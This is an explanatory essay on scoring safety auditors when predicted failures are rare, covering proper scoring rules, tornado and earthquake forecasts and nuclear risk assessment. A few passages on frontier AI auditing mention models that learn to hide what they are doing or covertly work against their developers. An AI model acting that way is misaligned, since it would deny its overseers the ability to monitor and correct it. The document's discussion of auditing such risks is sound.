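# Scoring safety auditors when the failures they predict almost never occur

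## Why outcomes alone cannot rank auditors of rare failures

A safety auditor is a person, organisation or AI system that judges how safe someone else's system is. Auditors examine nuclear plants, factories, airport checkpoints and, increasingly, the companies that build advanced AI. Much of what their clients want to know is about failures, the harmful events that an auditor warns of or rules out, such as a meltdown or a bomb on a plane. The worst failures almost never happen, which makes it hard to tell who is good at judging them. Someone who forecasts rain for tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained, but two auditors who give a catastrophe different low probabilities will most likely both see nothing happen, even if one is a better judge than the other.

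Suppose two auditors assess the same repeatedly deployed system. Auditor A puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 per deployment, auditor B at 1 in 10,000, and A is right. If the deployments are independent, the chance that 100 of them pass without a failure is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. B then scores better, because B gave the lower probability to a failure that did not happen. A client who ranks the auditors on results after 100 deployments therefore has about a 90% chance of picking the one who understated the risk tenfold. More deployments reduce the chance of this mistake, but slowly. After 1,000 there is still a 37% chance that nothing has failed, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5%.

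### What a proper score does

Would a better scoring formula help A? The best available are the proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating their true belief. A rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a strictly worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, and to McCarthy, who stated the general condition in 1956.

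Two rules matter most. Write q for the stated probability of failure and x for the outcome, 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − x)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened; it is never above zero, higher is better, and its unit is the nat. To see why honesty pays under the Brier score, take an auditor who believes the probability is p but states q. The expected score is

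$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The auditor cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. The expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only when q = p.

Some natural-looking formulas fail this test, including the absolute error |q − x|, an example in Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). The fault is severe for rare events, because auditor A, who believes the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, would halve the expected penalty by stating zero.

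But under any strictly proper rule, A scores worse on a record without failures, because A's higher number scores worse than the lower one after each deployment without a failure. Suppose the lower number scored no better after such a deployment. It would then have to score better after a failure, or an auditor who believed it would have no reason to state it. But then an auditor who believed the higher number, and so thought a failure more likely, would have even more reason to state the lower one. That would violate strict propriety, which requires that auditors expect their best score only when they state what they believe.

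On average A still comes out ahead. Since A's number is the true one, the algebra above puts the expected Brier gap at (0.001 − 0.0001)², or 0.00000081 per audit. The expected gap on the logarithmic score is

$$0.001\,\ln 10 + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999} \approx 0.0014 \text{ nats}.$$

A's average advantage comes entirely from failures, which a typical client will never see. On each deployment without a failure, B outscores A by about 0.0009 nats, while on a failure A outscores B by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

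The logarithmic gap, added up over a record, is the logarithm of how many times more probable that record was under A's numbers than under B's. A client who starts undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour needs a total gap of ln 20, or about 3 nats. At 0.0014 nats per audit, that takes about 2,100 audits on average, which will contain about two failures. One failure is never enough, because it adds only 2.3 nats. If both auditors' numbers were a thousand times smaller, the client would need about 2.1 million audits, but still about two failures. The number of audits matters only because it determines how many failures the client can expect to see.

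On the same reading, the 100 quiet deployments shift the odds to just 1.09 to 1 in B's favour, which is hardly any evidence. B looks like the better auditor because ranking turns that small lead into first and second place.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines a closely related case. It compares two forecasters of an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, one who states that probability and one who states a third of it. A forecaster wins only if a confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero. This requirement kept wrong rankings rare (0.05%), but even with 10,000 cases there was no winner 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the logarithmic score.

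The Brier and logarithmic scores also disagree about which errors are bad. Jewson (2018) points out in *The problem with the Brier score* that when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, because zero is closer to the true rate. Jewson thinks this disqualifies the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero minus infinity once a failure happens, but until then zero scores better than 1 in 400 under both rules.

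One way to avoid the wait is to know the true probability. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. In one experiment, they paused 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity at two dates each, asked 24 language models for the probabilities of later events such as disasters, and then replayed each city 1,000 times from the pause with fresh random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates its true probability, so they could compute the expected gap directly, without the luck of a single outcome. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of at most 5%, every model overestimated the risk. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. Collecting such clear evidence from real-world outcomes would take a very long time. But even 1,000 replays are too few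 to compare A and B, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be absent from all of them about 90% of the time. The method also requires a simulator, and nobody has one that can replay an AI company's next deployment.

### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score measures calibration and discrimination together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about a tenth of the cases that a well-calibrated auditor puts at 10% should fail. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that are more likely to fail. An auditor can have one without the other, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.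 Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the "10%" cardinals became pope, but the forecast is more useful. It also gets a better average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

For the Brier score one can separate the parts exactly. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Then

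$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency of failure, and is the same for every auditor of the same cases. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared distance between the failure frequency in each group and r. Reliability is a confusing name for calibration error, the average squared distance between the probability the auditor stated for a group and the failure frequency in that group.

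When a record contains no failures, every observed frequency is zero, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the score is the average square of the risks that the auditor stated. The score then no longer measures discrimination. An auditor who correctly identified the five most dangerous systems among a hundred gets no credit for it, and is penalized for assigning those five a high risk.

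### Flaws and false alarms

Evaluators can often check whether auditors find flaws, as well as whether they predict failures. A flaw is a defect that a system has now, whether or not it ever causes a failure, such as a crack in a pipe or an AI model's learned habit of hiding what it is doing. Flaws are usually more common than the failures they can lead to. Sometimes an expert can establish today whether a flaw is there, or can know because someone planted it, as airports do when they slip fake threats among real bags. If 20 out of 100 systems have a certain defect, then after one round an auditor who finds 18 of them looks different from one who finds 12.

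For verdicts of this yes-or-no kind the natural measures are the hit rate h, the share of flawed cases that an auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of sound cases that the same auditor flags. Neither depends on how common flaws are. What a client sees does depend on it. If a share π of all cases is flawed (the base rate), the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

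*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* works through a breast-screening example with a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 9% and a base rate of 1%. The same numbers can be applied to auditors. Among 1,000 systems, 10 are flawed, and the auditor flags 9 of them. The auditor also flags about 89 of the 990 sound systems, so only 9 of the 98 alarms are true. An auditor with respectable error rates is therefore wrong in about ten out of eleven alarms, and a client who keeps count may well conclude that the auditor is unreliable. For even half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

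Many people who work with such numbers for a living get this wrong. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which only 21% of 160 gynecologists could infer the chance of cancer from a positive mammogram. After training in counting cases, as in the paragraph above, 87% could. So a reputation for false alarms is weak evidence against an auditor until someone has counted the cases this way.

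Verdicts lose information too. If the rule is to pass every system with a risk below 1 in 100, A and B both pass the system, and no record, however long, can separate them. A score that depends only on which side of a limit a forecast falls is proper, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it is not strictly proper, because it treats all forecasts on the same side alike.

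Scoring auditors on the flaws they find, instead of the failures they predict, doesn't test whether they can estimate failure rates. An auditor may find every crack in a reactor's pipes and still not know how often a crack leads to a meltdown. Flaw-finding scores can help decide between estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 only if auditors who are better at finding flaws are also better at estimating failure rates, and that requires separate evidence.

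### Honesty, effort and rank

People who design scores for auditors may want the score to encourage honest reports, encourage hard work, or rank the auditors. When failures are rare, a score can do one of these well and the others badly.

Honesty is the easiest to secure, at least in theory. A proper scoring rule makes it the best policy from the first audit, provided that the auditor's pay rises linearly with the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a payment suited to earthquakes and eruptions. A forecaster who states q receives 1 − q in every period and, if the event happens, also receives ln q, which is a loss. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p, expected pay is p ln q + 1 − q, which peaks at q = p. But the peak is very flat. If A stated B's number under this contract, A's expected loss would be 0.0014, or 0.14% of the normal fee. A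 client who wanted a smaller number could easily make up that loss, so the rule gives A almost no incentive to be honest.

It also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, which is odd for safety audits. If A's warning leads the company to fix the system, nothing fails and A scores worse for having been useful. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. For yes-or-no events where this influence is bounded, the paper shows how to design rules under which the best-scoring report is close to what the forecaster believes once the report is out. With more than two outcomes, it proves that no rule achieves this.

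A scoring rule can make auditors report honestly what little they know without making it worth their while to learn more. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) models an expert who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who can pay a fixed price for each flip of the coin today. Under every proper scoring rule, the expert does best to report honestly what the flips suggest, but the number of flips worth buying depends on the rule.

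When failures are rare, payments based on the score must be impractically large to make testing worthwhile for an auditor. Suppose a month of testing costs an auditor 10,000 dollars and would correct an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to the true 1 in 1,000. This correction improves the Brier score by 0.00000081 on average, so the testing pays for itself only if each Brier point is worth over 12 billion dollars. On the logarithmic score, about 7 million dollars per nat would be enough, but a single failure would then cost even A, who had the right number all along, nearly 50 million dollars. Few auditors could sign such a contract, so in practice a client who wants effort will have to pay for something other than the score on outcomes.

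Ranking is the hardest of the three, and it damages the other two. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when only first place counts, contestants can raise their chance of winning by reporting more extreme numbers than they believe. When failures are rare, the temptation is always to report a lower number. If A knows that B will say 1 in 10,000 and cares only about finishing first after 100 deployments, A can raise its chance of winning from about 10% to about 90% by saying 1 in 11,000. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning. This restores honesty, but on a single deployment it would give A a chance of about 0.5000004 of beating B.

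Outcomes are a poor guide to who forecasts best, even in an honest contest on much easier questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones beat them by luck. The effect weakens when no contestant is close to perfect, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters' errors are less independent of one another than the simulated ones. Many of the events in those tournaments happened, whereas when failures are rare, luck nearly always favours auditors who underestimate the risk.

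The public record makes complacent auditors look better than they are between disasters, but this bias reverses when people start to pay attention only after a disaster. An auditor who gave every deployment a 50% chance of failure will then look far more accurate than A. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) discusses this as the "forecaster's dilemma", in which those who always predict calamity seem more accurate than skilled forecasters if forecasts count only when something terrible has happened.

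### Who audits advanced AI, and for what

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of the most capable AI systems as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices, based on access to non-public information. The paper recommends that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour of the AI system; theft of models or user data; and wider social harms, such as addiction to AI. Current auditors include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and SecureBio, both named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research also assesses the risk that developers lose control of models that covertly work against them, as it explains in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Leading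 AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Some of the failures on that list are common. Models write faulty code every day, so an auditor who predicts how often will soon have enough results to be scored on. But there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to score anyone against. A and B's 2,100 audits were also all of the same kind of system, whereas real AI systems keep changing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor's record on last year's model may not carry over to this year's, and the count of comparable deployments restarts long before it reaches the thousands.

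## Tornado and earthquake forecasts: choosing a score for rare events

Unlike auditors of AI, weather forecasters have thousands of comparable forecasts, each followed within hours by an outcome. They still made serious mistakes when they first scored forecasts of a rare event, and a client who scores auditors could easily make the same ones.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, stated twice a day for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results of the three months:

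| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. This strategy scores higher because percentage correct counts a false alarm as heavily as a hit, and Finley had 72 false alarms and only 28 hits. Yet Finley's warnings clearly contained information, since a tornado followed 28% of them but fewer than 1% of the other forecasts.

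Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first ignores the 2,680 easy cases and divides the hits by all the cases with a tornado, a warning or both:

$$\frac{28}{28+72+23} = 0.228.$$

The second score also removes the hits expected by chance. A hundred warnings scattered at random over the 2,803 forecasts would hit about 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted this number from both the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.216.

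That November the philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

$$h - f = \frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} = 0.549 - 0.026 = 0.523.$$

Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had written some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had written the rest. Finley's table is what one would expect if the infallible forecaster had written 52.3% of them. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on all three measures.

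The measures disagree about Finley because they weigh false alarms differently. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) explain in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that a forecaster maximizes any measure of this kind by warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds some threshold. For percentage correct the threshold is 50%. On Finley's record it is about 19% for Gilbert's first measure, and for Peirce's it is the base rate, 1.8%. One more hit adds 1/51 to Peirce's score and one more false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so each extra hit offsets almost 54 false alarms. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000, each extra hit would offset 999. That ratio might be sensible for meltdown warnings, but it should depend on how much misses and false alarms harm the client, and Peirce's measure bases it only on how rare the event is.

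The mathematician M. H. Doolittle adjusted Finley's percentage for chance and got 0.355, but doubted that any correction could make the percentage useful. He wrote that such an adjustment of mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

Finley's record of actual tornadoes was also unreliable. The reports came from just over 800 stations, which Finley considered too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The scores also depended on how strictly the scorer treated district boundaries. In 1887 a critic named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 on Gilbert's first measure and got 0.21, or 0.40 after taking adjacent districts into account. A client must likewise decide how much credit to give an auditor who warns of a failure in one part of a system when it happens in an adjacent part. Clayton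 argued in 1889 that scorers should state exactly how much latitude they allow, so that personal judgment doesn't influence the result.

### Scores that vanish as events get rarer

If tornadoes became ten times rarer and Finley kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, Peirce's score would still be 0.523. Gilbert's first measure would fall from 0.228 to 0.036, because there would be far fewer hits but about as many false alarms. So if a client uses Gilbert's measure to compare an auditor of common flaws with an auditor of rare ones, the result will mostly reflect the flaws' base rates.

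Measures that depend only on h and f don't have this problem, but they can still shrink towards zero, because rarer events are usually harder to forecast. Ferro and Stephenson show this with six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raise the amount of rain that counts as an event, h and f both fall towards zero, so h − f does too. On the rarest events, forecasters of very different skill can all score close to zero.

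Their remedy is to measure how fast the hit rate falls, instead of how high it is. The extremal dependence index is

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln f - \ln h}{\ln f + \ln h}.$$

The index runs from −1 to 1, and random warnings score 0 because they make h and f equal. It need not vanish as events become rarer. If a forecaster warns exactly as often as the event occurs, f is close to the base rate π when events are rare and hard to catch. If the hit rate then shrinks in proportion to π^s, the index tends to (1 − s)/(1 + s). Random guessing gives s = 1 and an index of 0. For the Eskdalemuir forecasts, the index settles near two-thirds, so s is about 0.2, and making the event ten times rarer lowers the hit rate by about 37%.

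The index is also harder to game than its predecessor, the extreme dependency score, which did not account for false alarms and gave a perfect 1 to anyone who warned every time. However, when h is 1, ln h is zero and the index equals 1 whatever the false-alarm rate. This is a small problem for weather services with hundreds of storms on file, but a serious one for an auditor with a single failure on record, whose hit rate can only be 0 or 1. An auditor who flagged 90 of 100 systems, including the one that failed, would get a perfect score.

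Ferro and Stephenson also insist that users first recalibrate the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. This is easy for rainfall, because users can change the amount of predicted rain that triggers a warning, but impossible when forecasts give only a yes or no. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, so although the formula gives his record a score of 0.72, Ferro and Stephenson would advise against using that score.

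The index also doesn't reduce the number of failures a client needs. Its standard error shrinks with the square root of that number, and extra cases without a failure barely help. If 1 case in 1,000 fails, the standard error formula implies that a client needs nearly 50 failures per auditor to distinguish one who catches half of them from one who catches 30%. Meteorologists do have that many events. Hitchens and Brooks (2014), in *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index*, applied a close variant of the index to US storm outlooks, and Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), of Croatia's weather service, are still studying the original.

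### Judging forecasters only by the disasters

Finley's percentage gave almost all the weight to days without tornadoes. After a disaster, people tend to make the opposite mistake of looking only at the day it happened. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in Italy in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite a calculation from the days before the earthquake that put the chance of a strong one in the area at around 1 in 1,000, which may well have been a good forecast.

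Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how badly this kind of judgment can go wrong. They simulated 10,000 values of a partly predictable quantity Y. For each value, they drew a signal μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew Y from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of Y. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it, and so always predicts disaster.

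They scored all three with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. The CRPS extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. It takes the Brier score of the stated probability that Y is at most z, for every threshold z, and adds up the results.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the largest 5% of outcomes | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
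| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases, but beats even the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes. If the signal predicts Y well enough, the perfect forecaster scores best on those outcomes too.

A proper scoring rule stops being proper once its weight depends on the outcome, because forecasters then do best by multiplying their true beliefs by the weights. If a client scores only the deployments that fail, every auditor does best by reporting a 100% chance of failure. If the client counts failures 1,000 times as heavily as successes, auditor A, who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, expects the best score by reporting 50%.

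Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall record looked poor when they scored the models only on about the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible for any model.

The weighted rules that they discuss put the weight on the thresholds, where it cannot depend on what happens:

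$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here F(z) is the stated probability that Y is at most z, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Setting w(z) to 1 above some high level and to 0 below it concentrates the score on extreme events but still counts every case, including those without an extreme event. This restores the right order, as the last column of the table shows. A second rule, the censored likelihood score, applies the full logarithmic score when the outcome is extreme and otherwise scores only the stated probability of an extreme outcome.

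These rules reward honest forecasts, but they don't make rare events more informative. If no outcome in the record exceeds the level, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to exceeding it, and the one who gave less wins, as auditor B did over auditor A. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a distribution prone to extremes and compared two imperfect forecasts of it. As they raised the level, their tests increasingly favoured the worse forecast, which understated the extremes. They also cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem that no test separates two fully specified hypotheses better than the ratio of their likelihoods. The plain logarithmic score already measures that ratio, so weighting the extremes cannot improve on it when one of the two forecasters is exactly right.

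A client who cares mainly about dangerous systems can safely narrow the record by selecting systems by forecast, but not by outcome. For example, the client can check how often failures occurred among the systems that an auditor rated as risky. Checking only how the auditor had rated the systems that failed runs into the forecaster's dilemma.

### Earthquake forecasts as bets

Earthquake scientists run organized contests between forecasting models. They divide a region into small cells, and each model gives the probability of at least one earthquake in each cell. Some of these contests used the parimutuel gambling score, which treats the models as gamblers at a racetrack. In every cell each model stakes one unit, a fraction p on "earthquake" and the rest on "no earthquake", and those who backed the actual outcome divide the pot in proportion to their bets. With an average bet of p̄, model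 i wins

$$\frac{p_i}{\bar p} - 1 \ \text{ after an earthquake,} \qquad \frac{1-p_i}{1-\bar p} - 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The score was attractive because it needs no separate reference model, works with alarms as well as probabilities, and doesn't require a model to forecast every cell.

Unfortunately it can favour the wrong model. Serafini and colleagues derive the expected winnings when the true probability is p*:

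$$\frac{(p_i - \bar p)(p^* - \bar p)}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}.$$

A model's expected profit is therefore positive whenever its forecast is on the same side of the average as the true probability, and for a given average the profit grows as the forecast moves further from that average. With only two models, the one closer to the truth has the higher expected profit, but with three or more the score is no longer proper. Suppose that a third auditor, who estimates 3 in 1,000, joins A and B, who estimate 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and that A is right as before. The third estimate pulls the average above the truth, and B now has the highest expected profit, about 3.5 times A's.

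Comparing each model separately with a common reference doesn't help, even though each comparison involves only two forecasts. Serafini and colleagues tried this with 10,000 cells and a reference forecast five times the true probability. The score preferred a forecast one third of the true probability 33% of the time and almost never preferred the correct one.

They recommend the Brier or logarithmic score instead, although with 10,000 cells these usually gave no verdict. The correct model predicts 10 earthquakes in that many cells and its rival about 3, but the correct model wins only if there are more than 12 under the Brier score, or more than 11 under the logarithmic score. By an extension of their method, an 80% chance of a correct verdict requires roughly 40,000 cells and 40 earthquakes with the logarithmic score, and roughly 60 earthquakes with the Brier score. That is far more than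 the two or so failures that would bring a client to odds of 20 to 1 between A and B, partly because a threefold difference is harder to detect than a tenfold one and partly because the test is stricter. Real earthquakes also cluster, so the cells are not independent and the number needed is probably higher.

Serafini and colleagues suggest that the Brier score can also compare models that cover different cells. A client should be wary of using it to compare auditors who judged different systems, because an auditor who judged only very safe systems and gave each a risk near zero would get an almost perfect score without any skill.

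### Experts who know nothing

All these scores compare forecasters with one another, so a client with only one auditor might prefer a pass-fail test, such as a calibration check. But an expert who knows nothing can pass a large class of such tests.

Foster and Vohra proved the first result of this kind in 1998, for calibration. A forecaster who watches past outcomes and chooses each forecast partly at random can be almost certain of ending up well calibrated, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs, provided the record is long enough and the outcomes cannot depend on the forecaster's latest random choice. In 2003, Sandroni extended the result to any test based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. If an expert who knows the true probabilities has, say, a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomized strategy gives an ignorant forecaster the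 same chance on every possible sequence. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* lists nine papers with similar results.

The proof of Sandroni's result treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass. By the minimax theorem, a player who can randomize in such a game does just as well moving first. Some random mixture of forecasts therefore passes without any knowledge of what Nature has chosen. When failures are rare, an auditor hardly needs to randomize, since forecasting "almost zero" every time looks well calibrated until the first failure.

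The result requires a true expert to pass whatever the true process is. Stewart relaxes this by giving the tester beliefs about which processes are likely and allowing true experts to fail with a small probability relative to those beliefs. Effective testing is then generally possible. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, instead restrict experts to theories whose parameters can be learned from data and then used for prediction, as in standard statistical models. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Experts who know the process pass this test, and ignorant ones cannot cheat their way through it. However, an honest auditor of very rare failures may have to name a date centuries away.

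A test can do more when it compares two experts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, assume that one expert knows the true probabilities and the other does not. They prove that a simple test, which raises or lowers each expert's reputation after each outcome, can identify the informed one. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the process, and the test reaches any desired precision within a fixed, finite time. An uninformed expert could pass a test of one expert by choosing forecasts at random from a suitable mixture, but that strategy fails when the other expert knows the true probabilities. *On comparison of expert* (2017) found only two earlier papers that had designed comparative tests.

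*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test of whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. If it rains on 40% of the days when one expert says 10% and another says 40%, the first expert fails. An expert who knows the true process is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do. False experts fail on all but a topologically small set of processes, though the processes in that set are not necessarily improbable. Even if none of the experts is informed, they cannot all manipulate a similar test at once.

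Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one expert knows the truth, which is a strong assumption for catastrophic risk, where every auditor may be wrong. If both are wrong, the test still picks a winner, and the client learns at most which one was less wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also guarantee that the test takes a finite time, but that time must depend on how large a disagreement the client wants to detect, because no test can separate two experts who say nearly the same thing. A and B disagree about the risk by a factor of ten, but on any single deployment their probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

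## Nuclear risk assessment: predicted meltdowns, real ones and near misses

Earthquake scientists need about 40 earthquakes to tell apart two forecasts that differ by a factor of three. The nuclear industry has had far fewer meltdowns than that, so its analysts estimate the risk from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Before they had this method, they guessed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a very severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

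### How an assessment adds up to a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates accident frequencies using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The frequency of each path is the frequency of the disturbance multiplied by the probabilities of the branches along it. A fault tree breaks down the failure of one safety system into component faults. If any one of several faults would disable the system, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If the system fails only when several faults coincide, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

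Take a plant, with made-up numbers, that loses outside power once every 20 years. Either of its two emergency diesel generators can keep the core cool. Each generator has a 1% chance of being out for maintenance, a 1% chance of failing to start and a 1% chance of breaking down while running, so it is unavailable about 3% of the time when the plant needs it. If the generators fail independently, both are unavailable 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of the time. The crew then has a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of this path to disaster is

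$$0.05 \times 0.0009 \times 0.1 = 0.0000045 \text{ per reactor-year},$$

or about 1 in 220,000. The sum over all such paths is the plant's core damage frequency. Core damage means widespread damage to the fuel, and is a slightly broader term than meltdown. Real assessments are enormous. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, describe one for the Swiss plant at Leibstadt with more than 200 initial disturbances, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation.

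The small tree's weak point is its assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, disables both. The frequency of core damage then more than doubles, to about 1 in 105,000. The probability of a shared failure is the hardest number to measure, yet it adds more to the risk than all the generators' ordinary faults together. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the extreme case of Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the complex's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing 12 together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

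### The 1975 study and Three Mile Island

The first full-scale PRA was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400 and directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It estimated that a core-melt accident would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. According to an NRC history, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of an executive summary that ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. In its 1978 report, the committee concluded that the study had greatly understated that uncertainty, but did not say that the estimates themselves were too low. The NRC then announced that it no longer regarded the study's figures for overall risk as reliable.

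The industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's figures could be too optimistic by at most a factor of 4, and are more likely too pessimistic.

In March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted. Wheatley and colleagues count fewer than 900 reactor-years of US operation by the end of that year. If the 1975 estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident by then was about 4%. If the true rate was ten times higher, exactly one accident was about seven times as likely as under the 1975 estimate. The accident therefore supported the Lewis committee's complaint, since the stated error bounds mattered a great deal, but a single meltdown could not show that the estimate was wrong.

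The study predicted the likely kind of accident rather well. It had rated a loss of coolant through a small break as more likely than one through a large break, according to the encyclopedia site Knowledge (XXG), and a stuck valve amounts to a small break.

### Predictions against the world's record

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, collected recent PRA results for 61 US reactors. The estimated core damage frequencies ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. This average matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, because the newer assessments include earthquakes, fires and floods, for which the older one gave no core damage figures.

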